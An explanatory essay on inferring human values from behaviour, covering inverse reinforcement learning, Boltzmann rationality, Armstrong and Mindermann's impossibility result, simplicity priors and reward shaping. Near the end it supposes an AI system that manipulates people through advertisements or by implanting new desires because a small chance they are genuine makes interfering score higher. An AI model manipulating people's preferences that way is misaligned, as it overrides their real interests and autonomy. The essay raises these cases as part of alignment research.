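# How much an AI must assume about human thinking to learn human values

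## What does it take to infer values from behaviour?

Value inference means trying to work out what a person wants from evidence such as their actions, ratings or words. AI researchers study it because they often cannot write down the goal they want a machine to pursue, and having the machine learn the goal from people seems a natural alternative. But behaviour depends both on what a person wants and on how well they pursue it. A machine that observes only behaviour must therefore assume something about how people pursue their goals before it can learn what those goals are.

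*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks. The student loses sleep over it and misses the deadline anyway. Most people would say that the student underestimated the work. But an observer who knew only when the student wrote and when the paper was submitted could also conclude that the student wanted to finish late, and perhaps overestimated the work and had hoped to finish even later. The observer could also conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing.

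To help the student, a machine would need to know which explanation is correct. If the student underestimated the work, the machine should warn them that papers take longer than they think and suggest starting earlier. If the student likes to finish late, the warning would only annoy them, and the machine might instead delay the work further. If the student enjoys the nights of writing, then, as Shah and colleagues point out, the machine could delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

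Psychologists have decent evidence for the ordinary reading, which they call the planning fallacy. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked 37 psychology students when they would hand in their theses. The average best guess was 33.9 days. Those who finished took 55.5 days on average, and fewer than a third of the group met their own prediction. When asked to assume that everything would go as poorly as it possibly could, the students still guessed only 48.6 days on average.

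The psychologists could call this an error because they had asked for a prediction, but a log of working hours contains none. According to *Self-regulation of time*, some researchers also find that people underestimate how long tasks take, while others find a mixture of under- and overestimates. A machine with a built-in correction for the planning fallacy would therefore still rely on an assumption about this particular student, which could be wrong.

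### Rewards, planners and policies

Researchers describe the ambiguity using terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A *state* is the situation at one moment, such as having eleven days left and four pages written. An *action* is something the person can do in that state, such as write or rest. The *world model* lists the possible states and actions and gives the chance that each action leads from one state to another. For the student, it includes how fast pages really accumulate.

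A *reward function*, R, gives a number to each action in each state, and it serves as a formal stand-in for what the person values. A *policy*, π, is a full description of what someone does, or how likely they are to do it, in every state, including states in which nobody has ever watched them. Between the two sits the *planner*, p, the process that turns a reward function into a policy. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, put all of a person's rationality, irrationality and biases into the planner and write the relation as

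p(R) = π

A *decomposition* of the observed policy is a planner and a reward function that together produce it. The formula leaves out the world model because it holds the world fixed. Shah and colleagues study people acting in several environments, so their planner takes both a world model and a reward function as inputs.

The student's mistaken estimate belongs in the planner, because the world model describes how long the paper really takes. Shah and colleagues use simulated agents to show how much such a mistake can matter. The agents cross a grid towards a reward and sometimes slip sideways. An overconfident agent underestimates the chance of slipping, so it takes the shortest path, right beside a large area of penalties. An underconfident agent takes a much longer path to avoid penalties that it was unlikely to hit. Both agents want the same things and differ only in their planners,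 but an observer who assumed that both planned perfectly would conclude that the overconfident agent cares little about the penalties and the underconfident agent cares a great deal.

### An assumption about how reliably people choose

Anyone who wants to get from π back to R has to put something in for p. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* names the three most common choices. Optimality means that the person always takes the best action. Boltzmann rationality means that better actions are more likely, and causal entropy maximisation is a close relative of it that also allows for randomness in the person's later choices. The Boltzmann version gives the probability of action a in state s as

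P(a | s) = exp(β × Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β × Q(s, a′))

where the sum runs over all the actions a′ open to the person. Q(s, a) is the value of the action: its reward now plus the rewards the person can expect afterwards, with each further step of delay shrinking a reward by the discount factor γ. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the better action.

Suppose the student can start a paper six weeks or four weeks before the deadline. The work takes five weeks, so the early start is worth more to the student, say 2 compared with 1. With β at 0.5, exp(0.5 × 2) is about 2.72 and exp(0.5 × 1) is about 1.65, so the chance of an early start is 2.72 / (2.72 + 1.65), or 62%. With β at 5, it is 99.3%. With β at 0, it would be 50% whatever the values were, so the student's choices would carry no information about what the student wants.

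A student who prefers to start papers early may still start late on ten in a row, because they misjudge the work in the same way every time. A machine inferring the student's values from this behaviour might compare two hypotheses, that an early start is worth 1 more to the student than a late one, or that it is worth 1 less. Each late start is exp(β) times as probable under the second hypothesis, so ten of them favour it by about 148 to 1 at β = 0.5, and by more than 10²¹ to 1 at β = 5. The more reliable the machine assumes the student to be (the higher β is), the more confidently it infers the wrong preference.

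Rohin Shah made the same point in an interview with Filan (2020). If a person makes a systematic mistake, a Boltzmann model can keep the true reward only by treating the mistake as random, like a coin that happens to land tails every time. Inferring that the person wants to act that way explains the behaviour much more easily. Shah still thought the formula was pretty reasonable for someone who knows little about a person's biases, because it gives every action some probability and better actions a higher one.

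Economists use the same formula, which they call the multinomial logit, but interpret it differently. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys models in which the person always picks the best option, and the choices look random only because the observer cannot see everything that affects them. If a student rests tonight instead of writing, the choice could be a mistake or, as in the economists' models, the best option given a headache that nobody recorded. The two explanations can give identical probabilities for a single choice like this, but they imply different answers about whether a helper should have nudged the student back to the desk.

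### Why not just copy the person?

A machine could instead learn the policy directly by imitation, which needs no theory of the planner. But a machine that imitated the student faithfully would also start its papers a month ahead and miss its deadlines. Christiano, in an essay on goal inference, writes that a perfectly accurate model of a person leads to "human mimicry and no farther." To do better than the person, the machine needs to know which parts of the behaviour are mistakes, and it has to learn this from a theory of the planner. Christiano therefore considers modelling human error the main part of the problem.

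A reward function can also carry over to settings where there is no behaviour to copy. Denmark has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, and the tax has varied too little to predict the effect of a lower one from past changes. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues used Danish car owners' choices under the high tax to estimate what they want, then computed what they would do under other taxes. Rawat and Rust also report an experiment by Fu and colleagues with a simulated four-legged ant. After two of its legs stopped working, an ant trained by imitation failed completely, while one trained on a recovered reward found a new way to crawl. The guarantee behind the second method holds only if the world has no chance events and the reward does not depend on the action taken.

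A helper usually does different things from the person it helps. Steinhardt and Evans note that most of the actions in records of human life are ones a software agent would never perform. An assistant that can move meetings and send reminders learns little about how to use those abilities by copying someone who types, so it has to know what the person is trying to achieve by typing.

### From revealed preference to machine learning

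Economists were inferring preferences from choices long before computer scientists were. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference in terms of choice, so that economics could do without mental states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* entry, this approach was highly influential at the time, but economists have largely not followed it and mostly still treat preferences as mental states. They continued to use choices as evidence of preferences, however. Daniel McFadden inferred preferences from single choices in 1973, and John Rust extended his work to choices made over time in 1987.

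Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell brought the problem into machine learning in 2000 with *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal and looked for the reward function behind it, reversing ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts from a reward function and looks for good behaviour. They wanted the reward function both to teach machines skilled behaviour and to find out what a natural system, such as an animal, is optimising. They called it "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*). They also saw that many reward functions fit any given behaviour, even if that behaviour is assumed to be optimal, and suggested choosing one under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by as much as possible.

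This whole family of methods is now called *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL). The methods take records of what someone did in each state, usually together with a world model, and output a reward function. The largest published application Rawat and Rust know of is a Google Maps project that used 110 million trips to infer how travellers trade off factors such as traffic, distance, hills and scenery, and then used the result to recommend better routes.

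A *reward model* learns from people's ratings instead of their actions in the world. People mark which of two AI outputs they prefer, and a neural network learns to score the preferred outputs higher, using a formula much like the Boltzmann one. Developers then train an AI system to produce outputs that score well, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, the roboticist Anca Dragan groups RLHF with the earlier work on inferring rewards, as part of a general move away from objectives that engineers write by hand.

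The most recent of these methods is *persona inference* by language models, the systems behind chatbots. The model reads text, such as the student's emails to a supervisor, and estimates the writer's goals, beliefs and character. It may state this estimate when asked, or the estimate may show only in how it replies. Nobody has to write down a planner, so the model's assumptions about how people act on their wants come mostly from its training.

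### Predicting people and knowing what they value

Some of these methods predict well what people will do next, but accurate prediction does not by itself show that a method has found what people value. In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues applied a form of IRL to taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and, by Rawat and Rust's account, correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes they had held back for testing.

Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, separate behavioural preferences, which describe a person's choices, from mental preferences, which reflect the person's well-being. They imagine someone who receives the files of two candidates in alphabetical order and picks A. An observer concludes that A looked like the better candidate, but the person never read the files and just likes whatever is on top of the pile. In a more extreme case, someone knows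 what would make them happy but, through some fault or a bad rule of thumb, consistently does the opposite. Because those choices are consistent, an economist could write down a preference that predicts every one of them, even though it would be the reverse of what the person wants.

How much this matters depends on what the inferred reward is for. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) distinguishes between using IRL to imitate an expert and using it to learn preferences. For imitation, the reward can be unrelated to the expert's real intentions as long as it improves the imitation. Learning preferences requires a reward that reflects those intentions, and a test of predictive accuracy will not show whether it does.

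Steinhardt and Evans describe a case where the model that better predicts a person's behaviour can be wrong about what the person values. A person spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks will predict their actions correctly 99% of the time. A model that includes the goal could in principle be right every day, but a small error in how it represents the link between the task and the goal could drop its accuracy below 99%. Choosing the more accurate model would then mean choosing the wrong one. One could object that more detailed observation would show which model is right, since people study for an exam differently from how they read for fun. Steinhardt and Evans call this objection reasonable, but reply that in language modelling, simple models that ignored grammatical structure had long predicted the next word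 better than models built around it.

More detail would help in cases like that one, where the rival accounts predict slightly different actions, but not where they predict the same ones. Christiano imagines having a complete lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and unlimited computing power to study it. Even then, he considers the problem of working out what the person wants to be wide open. Armstrong and Mindermann likewise assume an observer that already knows the whole policy and can predict every action, so further watching would teach it nothing. They prove that without assumptions about the planner, the observer cannot rule out any possible reward function.

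## Can values be inferred with no assumptions about how people plan?

The proof is short. Armstrong and Mindermann call a planner p and a reward function R *compatible* with a policy π if p(R) = π. For any policy π, we can define a planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. This planner and any reward function, however absurd, are therefore compatible with π.

Armstrong and Mindermann call this proof trivial, but it shows that behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function. The theorem also shows that behaviour can rule out a planner only if no reward function could make that planner produce it. For example, after seeing someone eat cake, an observer can conclude that the person's planner is not one that refuses cake under every reward function, but can conclude little more.

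### Five explanations of a person eating cake

Suppose a person eats cake whenever they are near a cake shop and never eats it at home, although there is cake in the fridge. These two behaviors make up the person's whole policy. Three other policies are possible: eating cake in both places, in neither, or only at home. A reward function here assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each of four options, which are eating and abstaining in each place.

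Most people would probably say this person is trying to avoid cake but gives in near the shop. In that interpretation, the reward function, R_health, gives 1 for abstaining and 0 for eating, both at home and near the shop. The planner, p_lapse, takes the better action at home but eats near the shop whatever the reward function is. Someone else might say the person just prefers fresh cake, so even the first interpretation involves a choice.

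Armstrong and Mindermann construct three more pairs directly from the policy and call them degenerate. The first combines an *indifferent planner*, p_π, which ignores the reward function and always returns π, with a reward of zero for everything. On this account, the person cares about nothing and just happens to act this way. The second combines a *greedy planner*, p_g, which picks the action with the highest immediate reward, with the reward function R_π, which gives 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to anything else. On this account, the person wants to do exactly what they do and never makes a mistake. The third combines an *anti-greedy planner*, −p_g, which picks the action with the lowest immediate reward, with −R_π, so that the person gets every choice wrong.

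The same reversal works on any pair. For a planner p, define the negative planner −p by

−p(R) = p(−R)

so that −p does with a reward function what p would do with its opposite. Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π, and every compatible pair has a compatible opposite. The opposite of the lapse reading is a person who wants cake everywhere and, at home, reliably picks the option they like less.

A machine that tried to maximise the person's reward would behave very differently under these pairs:

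| Pair | Reward near the shop (eat / abstain) | Reward at home (eat / abstain) | What the machine would try to bring about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent planner, zero reward (p_π, 0) | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | Nothing in particular |
| Greedy planner (p_g, R_π) | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | Cake near the shop, none at home, as now |
| Anti-greedy planner (−p_g, −R_π) | −1 / 0 | 0 / −1 | Cake at home, none near the shop |
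| Lapse reading (p_lapse, R_health) | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | No cake anywhere |
| Negated lapse reading (−p_lapse, −R_health) | 0 / −1 | 0 / −1 | Cake everywhere |

All five pairs predict the same behaviour. The four with a non-zero reward recommend four different policies, which are all the policies there are.

### How much could the machine lose?

A cautious machine might look for something to do that turns out tolerably well whichever reward function is right. The *regret* of a policy m under a reward function R measures how far it falls short:

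Reg(m, R) = V*(R) − V(m, R)

Here V(m, R) is the total reward the machine can expect from following m, and V*(R) is the highest total that any policy could reach. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a theorem about the worst case. Whatever policy m the machine follows,

max over R of Reg(m, R) ≥ ½ × max over m′ and R of Reg(m′, R)

In words, some reward function makes the machine's regret at least half as large as regret can ever be.

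Suppose the machine decides for the person once near the shop and once at home. The person's reward function might give −1 to whatever the machine picks and 1 to whatever it rejects. The machine would then get a total of −2 when it could have got 2, so its regret would be 4, the maximum. Any machine that makes a definite choice in each place could have a regret of 4. A machine that tosses a coin in each place has an expected total reward of 0 under this reward function, and its expected regret is at most 2 under any reward function.

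No policy has a lower worst-case regret than tossing a coin, because every reward function has an opposite. If a policy earns v under a reward function whose possible totals run from −2 to 2, it earns −v under the opposite one. Its regrets are 2 − v and 2 + v, which add up to 4, so at least one is 2 or more. Tossing a coin is therefore the best protection against the worst case, even though it uses nothing the machine learned by watching the person.

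Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, proved the theorem for a machine whose reward signal may be wrong. They imagine a household robot whose sensor reports maximum reward when it stands in the shower. The robot could bake cakes instead, but it has no evidence to rule out that the sensor is right about showers and wrong about cakes. The result did not surprise them, because they had allowed every possible kind of corruption, which left no connection between the signal and the true reward. In Armstrong and Mindermann's setting, the planner takes the place of the faulty sensor. An anonymous reviewer for the 2018 NeurIPS conference, where their paper appeared, thought that adapting the theorem had taken little work and advised them to emphasize their argument about simplicity more.

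Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), contains a similar result for a machine that must allow for many reward functions at once. In the simplest case, there are two states, and the true reward function favours one of them. The machine can do no better than alternate between them, which loses half of the attainable reward whichever one is favoured.

These are statements about the worst case, and a machine could reasonably ignore absurd reward functions if it had grounds for thinking them unlikely. Behaviour alone does not supply the grounds. The probability of the observed policy, given a reward function, is

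P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p)

where the sum runs over all planners. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this has no value until someone specifies P(p), the probability of each planner. One could try treating all planners as equally likely. In the cake example, a planner assigns one of the four policies to each reward function. Exactly a quarter of all planners turn R_health into the observed behaviour, exactly a quarter turn −R_health into it, and the same goes for every other reward function. So the behaviour is equally probable whatever the person wants, and the machine ends up believing just what it believed before it looked.

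### Would the simplest explanation be the right one?

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. This preference seems likely to rule out the degenerate pairs. Describing an indifferent planner seems to require an enormous table of everything the person would ever do, whereas a description of a few wants and a method of pursuing them might be much shorter.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that the table is unnecessary. They measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object. Any program that describes a compatible pair can be used to compute the person's behaviour, π, by running the planner on the reward function. A short addition turns this program into one for the indifferent pair. It computes π, makes the new planner return π whatever the reward function is, and sets the reward to zero. If the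 original program is a billion bits long and the addition is a hundred, the program for the indifferent pair is a billion and one hundred bits long.

The other degenerate pairs are nearly as short. R_π needs an instruction that runs π and checks whether an action matches the result. The greedy planner needs a loop that compares the rewards of the available actions, and reversing a pair takes two minus signs. Armstrong and Mindermann call a programming language reasonable if such constructions never add more than some modest number of bits, c. They prove that in any reasonable language, all three degenerate pairs are within c bits of the shortest compatible pair (Proposition 7), and a compatible pair and its opposite are within c bits of each other (Proposition 8).

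Neither proposition establishes which pair is shortest, and a small difference in length can matter a great deal because the usual way of turning complexity into probability halves the probability for each extra bit. Ten bits change the odds by a factor of about a thousand, and a hundred bits by about 10³⁰. If the lapse reading were the shortest and the indifferent pair were a hundred bits longer, a machine using this rule would choose the lapse reading with near certainty, and both propositions would still be true. The NeurIPS reviewer made a related complaint that the submitted version's results meant little without an upper limit on the constant.

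To show that simplicity favours the wrong answer, one must also show that the acceptable pair is much longer than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann state this as Conjecture 9 and describe their arguments for it as mostly qualitative.

### How complicated is a reasonable account of a person?

Armstrong and Mindermann's main argument is that a reasonable pair of planner and reward function contains a lot of detail about the person's mistakes. The pair can be used to calculate how far the person falls short of their own goals in every possible situation. This is trivial for the degenerate pairs, because the person either never falls short or always does so by the same amount. For a real person, the calculation would have to cover biases such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects a judgement. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed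 how much they were willing to pay for goods. Armstrong and Mindermann write that a complete account would have to explain why this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and specify how strong it is in one particular person.

They also argue that the behaviour does not already contain the detail, because people who see the same behaviour judge it differently. Miller (1984) found that Americans and Indians explained the same acts in systematically different ways. Slovic and Tversky (1974) asked people about the Allais paradox, a set of gambles in which common choices conflict with the standard theory of rational choice. People disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. This is decent evidence that a reasonable account involves choices that the behaviour does not settle. It is weaker evidence that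 the account must be long, because twenty yes-or-no choices would add only twenty bits.

The last argument is that nobody has found a simple way to infer a reasonable planner and reward from behaviour, although people have thought about human rationality for thousands of years. Christiano had expressed similar doubts in 2015, in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He thought the problem would stay very hard even with the essay's complete lookup table, and even for a human making simple decisions in a toy universe. He also doubted that describing how people depart from the rational pursuit of their goals would be any easier than describing all of human behaviour.

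This argument shows only that the reasonable pair is long, whereas Conjecture 9 is that it is longer than the alternatives. Any program that reproduces a person's behaviour will be long, since a brain is complicated. The shortest such program may work by representing what the person wants and how they go about getting it. The reasonable pair would then be the shortest, and the degenerate pairs would be slightly longer because they add code to a program for π.

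Armstrong and Mindermann's argument about mistakes is a partial answer. If the reasonable pair determines both the behaviour and a detailed record of errors, its program would be longer than a program for the behaviour alone, unless a short program can calculate the errors from the behaviour. The submitted version of the paper assumed that none can, which remains unproved. The reviewer first called this assumption strong and unjustified, then found the explanation in the authors' response convincing and raised the paper's score.

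The opposite pair is a problem even if the conjecture is false and the shortest program does contain a reward function and a planner. A program could describe a person as maximising utility, as economists tend to, or as minimising a cost function, as control engineers do with machines. The second kind of program would contain the same numbers with the sign reversed, and might be a few bits shorter or longer depending on the programming language. A machine that took the reversed numbers to be the person's reward function would work to make the person as badly off as possible.

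### Physics has the same problem

One could make a similar argument against physics. Physicists explain events with laws and starting conditions, but one could replace the laws with a single law that lists everything that ever happens. By the same wrapping trick, this law would be only a few bits longer than the best existing theory. Few people conclude from this that favoring simpler theories is useless in physics, so perhaps they should not conclude that it is useless for inferring preferences either.

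In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong compares general relativity with a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No observation could favour one over the other, but an engineer can use either because their predictions are identical. Two accounts of a person's preferences can also make identical predictions, but it matters a great deal which one a machine acts on. A reader's comment under the essay gives two examples. A person may be drinking coffee by mistake and be better served by help with cutting down. Or their mistake may be never having tried heroin, since they would want it once they had. Each account fits what the person does if it is paired with a suitable theory of human error.

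This comparison explains why a wrong answer about preferences would be harmful, but the claim that a simplicity rule would give one still depends on Conjecture 9.

### Can a stricter idea of simplicity help?

Choosing a different programming language might avoid this result, which Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge is false in some languages. A programmer could design one in which the single symbol 0 stands for the lapse reading and every other pair takes a million symbols. The complexities that any two languages assign differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large, and there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. A language in which human wants and mistakes were short to describe would solve the problem, but its designer would have built the theory of human planning into it.

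Another possibility is to count running time as well as length, but this would not penalise the indifferent planner, which runs π only once and so is as fast as the behaviour itself. It would penalise a greedy planner that has to work out the reward of every available action, because each calculation means running π again. With a thousand actions, that planner would be about a thousand times slower than the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that the greedy planner can avoid this delay if it is allowed to read the program that computes R_π, because it can then recognise the kind of program and run π directly.

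Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function does not help either, because each degenerate pair has one part that is about as simple as possible. Requiring both parts to be about equally complex would rule out all three pairs, but one could then divide the situations into two groups and use the indifferent pair in one and the greedy pair in the other. In machine learning, the nearest equivalent to a preference for short programs is *regularisation*, which penalises a model for being complicated. In his introduction to *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, a version of Armstrong's argument, Rohin Shah notes that the proof does not clearly apply to every such penalty, though he thinks it suggests that they would fail too.

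Observing the person in more environments can rule out more explanations of their behaviour. Suppose someone leaving the office turns left in a town where the bakery is on the left, and right in a town where it is on the right. If the reward function can mention only the situation (leaving the office) and the action (turning left or right), the greedy pair cannot explain both turns with a single R_π, because a greedy planner ignores where the streets lead. The indifferent planner can still return the observed behaviour in each town, but requiring planners to respond to the reward function would exclude it.

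Observing a person in more towns never rules out the pair made up of the opposite planner and the opposite reward function. If a planner p takes a world model M as well as a reward function R, its negative is defined by −p(M, R) = p(M, −R). Then −p(M, −R) = p(M, R) in every world, including worlds where nobody has ever watched the person. For example, someone who heads for the bakery because they love cake takes the same route in every town as someone who hates cake and is extremely good at frustrating themselves.

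### How far does common sense get?

Most people would exclude the second of those two at once. Doing so would take only one bit of information, which is that people usually try to get what they want rather than avoid it. A commenter on Armstrong's essay describes picking up a knife in the kitchen one morning and making a sandwich with it, when they could have stabbed themselves instead. Any reward function that rates the stabbing at least as highly as making the sandwich is surely wrong, so this example rules out both the opposite of a sensible reward function and the reward function that is always zero.

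Armstrong agreed that it is easy to reject any particular absurdity. He worried that many other reward functions are simpler than the right one, and that anyone who added enough examples to exclude them all would end up writing the right one by hand. The commenter replied that each test removes a large share of the candidates at once, and that a reward function trained on a reasonable amount of such data might generalise. Neither had a result about how many tests it would take. They agreed that some assumptions are necessary but disagreed about how many.

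Another commenter proposed requiring that the reward function be simple and that the person be much better than chance at achieving it. This excludes all of the degenerate pairs in the cake example, at least in spirit. The commenter noticed that the requirements also tend to select things people pursue because they help with almost any goal, rather than what people want for its own sake. A reply raised a different problem. Suppose that human activity is, for reasons nobody understands, making a terrible future more likely than random activity would. A machine that assumed people were good at getting what they want would infer that they want the terrible future.

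### Measuring goals by intelligence

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, has developed the idea of competence much further. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), she mentions Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that behaviour alone cannot reveal goals, and says she argues the opposite. She proposes attributing a goal to an agent only if the agent's behaviour is an unusually intelligent way of achieving it.

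For a chess program, the goal of winning takes perhaps a page to state, along with the rules. Any program that wins as often as this one within the same time will be much more complicated than that page. The difference in complexity is roughly Kosoy's measure of how intelligently the program pursues the goal. The measure also counts computing time, since a short program could win by trying every possible game if it had unlimited time, and it subtracts the complexity of the agent's beliefs. For R_π, the goal of making exactly the moves that this program makes, the difference is around zero, because stating the goal takes about as much information as the program itself.

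The other bad explanations also do poorly on Kosoy's measure. If the reward is always zero, a program that does nothing achieves as much as the chess program. If the goal is to lose, a program that plays at random does better than one that keeps winning. The measure therefore excludes the opposite pair, which could not be excluded by length, speed or extra environments.

It does so by assuming that agents are good at achieving their goals relative to how complicated those goals are. This assumption about planners is much less specific than a list of human biases, and it may well be a good one. It doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, which applies when no such assumption is made.

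How well the measure would deal with human mistakes is less clear. Kosoy suspects that much of the research on irrational behaviour would not replicate, and expects the rest to be explained by limited computation or information, noise, and errors that become negligible as an agent gains resources. She points out that people recognise irrational behaviour as irrational and often change it once they learn about it. The person who walks past the cake shop would fit this description if they started taking another street when someone mentioned the pattern. If they did not, the measure would have to compare a goal that includes eating cake when near the shop with one under which doing so is a lapse. These goals differ by a few bits, and so do the programs that would achieve them, so it is hard to see how the measure could reliably distinguish between them.

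The mathematics is also unfinished. Kosoy had conjectured that a sufficiently intelligent agent has an essentially unique goal. In the discussion of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, a reader asked whether one could change the goal in situations far from anything the agent does. Kosoy agreed that the conjecture as stated was "obviously false", because one can change the value of everything that follows an action the agent never takes. Kosoy also suggested ways to repair it. The values of untried actions matter for a machine meant to help, since it may recommend one of them.

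### Is this Hume's problem?

Armstrong and Mindermann describe their result as an instance of David Hume's eighteenth-century claim that, without a further assumption, statements about what ought to be do not follow from statements about what is. They compare behaviour to the "is" and the reward function to the "ought".

The comparison is imperfect, because what a person wants may simply be another fact about them, which other evidence could reveal even if their behaviour does not. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves give an example in which Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, can lose only if he holds the two remaining tens, and calls his bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that he probably does not have the tens. Or she may be attracted to him, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confident manner that he does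 have them. Her action is the same either way, but if she were a computer program, one could inspect it to see whether it estimated her chances of winning from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether it called when those chances were good or when they were bad.

A programmer may have labelled a variable "probability of winning", but the parts of Alice's brain have no labels. To infer her motives from her brain activity, an observer would need a way to tell which activity represents a chance of winning and which represents a wish to win. This is difficult, but it seems more like a scientific problem than like Hume's problem of deriving an "ought" from an "is".

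The comparison holds up better in an example from Armstrong's essay. A simple agent keeps pressing one button. If an outsider presses a switch, the agent changes to a second button, and pressing the switch again changes it back. That is the agent's complete program, so there is nothing more to learn about how it works. The agent might still want to press the first button, in which case the switch interferes with it, like coercive brain surgery. Or it might always have wanted to press the second, in which case the switch frees it from a constraint. Or the switch might change which button it enjoys.

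A reader suggested that biology would settle the matter for a living creature, because a switch that reduces the creature's evolutionary fitness has damaged it. Christiano considers a similar standard. He thinks the most likely principled answer to what the human brain is optimising is something like reproductive success, and that this is not the answer anyone is looking for. He also thinks better cognitive science might answer the question about human goals, but would more likely show that the question was not well defined. If he is right, somebody has to decide what should count as a person's goal, and Hume's point applies. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, another of Armstrong's essays, takes this view. It treats attributing preferences to someone as a stance we adopt in order to satisfy those preferences rather than to predict what the person will do.

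The choice has practical consequences because a machine might be able to press the switch. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and concludes from their purchases that they really like the products. In a more worrying version, the machine is nearly certain that this is manipulation but leaves a small probability that the new desires are genuine. Suppose serving a person's existing wants is worth 10. The machine could instead give them a new desire that is very easy to satisfy, which would be worth 100 if genuine but would reduce the value of their existing wants to 9.5. If it assigns a 1% chance to the new desire being genuine, interfering is worth 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 9.5, or about 10.4. That is more than 10, so it interferes.

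Knowing what a person wants is also not enough to establish what a machine ought to do. For example, even if everyone agreed that someone wanted heroin, it would not follow that a machine ought to provide it.

### What is left to assume

Armstrong and Mindermann use the term *normative assumptions* for beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They think people must share some of these assumptions, because otherwise people would not agree so often about one another's motives. They consider simplicity too weak an assumption and Boltzmann rationality too strong, because it leaves out systematic mistakes. They hope that a few assumptions of intermediate strength would let a machine learn the rest from data.

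A strong assumption may be enough for some tasks. Christiano thinks that in a narrow enough domain, such as driving from one place to another, people behave almost rationally and a simple model of their errors is approximately right. He doubts that such a model would work for designing a city or running a company, where the consequences of a decision are much harder to contain.

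## If people are assumed to be nearly rational, how exact must the assumption be?

If people are Boltzmann-rational and the machine correctly assumes so, it can rule out the indifferent and anti-greedy planners. It can also infer much of what someone wants from their behavior, but not everything, even with unlimited data. If people are only nearly Boltzmann-rational, the inferred reward function may be slightly off or completely wrong, depending on where the model is inaccurate.

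### What a Boltzmann-rational person leaves open

Rawat and Rust compare the number of unknowns an observer wants to infer with the number of values that can be learned from behaviour. In a world with 10 states and 4 actions, a policy consists of 30 independent numbers, because each state has four action probabilities and the fourth follows from the other three. By their formula, the discount factor, the rewards and the chances of moving between states come to 431 unknowns. They describe this as "more equations than unknowns", which is the wrong way round. An observer who already knows the discount factor and the chances of moving between states must still infer 40 rewards, one for each action in each state, from 30 numbers, which are too few to determine them.

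The shortfall exists because choices depend only on differences in value. Rearranging the Boltzmann formula gives

β × (Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)) = log(P(a | s) / P(a′ | s))

If we know β, we can therefore infer how much more a person values one action than another from how often they choose it over the other. We cannot infer whether both actions are good or both are bad, or how much of an action's value is immediate and how much comes later.

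Two students, Ana and Ben, have each finished a draft. They can submit it immediately, which is worth 1 to each of them, or revise it first and then submit it. Ana dislikes revising (−1) but likes submitting a better paper (3). Ben loves revising (17) but hates submitting the revised paper (−17). With a discount factor of 0.9, revising first is worth −1 + 0.9 × 3 = 1.7 to Ana and 17 − 0.9 × 17 = 1.7 to Ben. If β is 1, each revises 67% of the time, so an observer can't tell them apart no matter how many times they make this choice.

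Ben's rewards are Ana's after a change that researchers call *reward shaping*. To shape a reward function R, we pick any number h(s) for each state and set

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × E[h(s′)] − h(s)

where E[h(s′)] is the average of h over the states to which the action may lead. The person gets a bonus for entering a state and pays it back, with interest, on leaving. Here h is 20 for having a revised paper and 0 otherwise, so Ben gets 0.9 × 20 = 18 more than Ana for revising and 20 less for submitting afterwards. Because the bonus and the repayment cancel, no choice changes.

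If an action can lead to several outcomes, moving reward from one outcome to another also leaves behaviour unchanged, as long as the average reward stays the same. According to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, by Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate, these are the only two kinds of change that don't affect Boltzmann-rational behaviour. Neither changes how the reward function ranks policies, so a machine with the right planner, discount factor and world model will rank every policy just as the person's true reward function does.

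The guarantee covers only the world in which the machine watched the person. Changes in their situation would separate Ana from Ben:

| Situation | Value of submitting at once | Value of revising first, for Ana | Value of revising first, for Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| As observed (γ = 0.9) | 1 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| An assistant revises the draft at no cost to the student | 1 | 2.7 | −15.3 |
| Revised papers arrive too late to submit | 1 | −1 | 17 |
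| As observed, but with γ = 0.95 | 1 | 1.85 | 0.85 |

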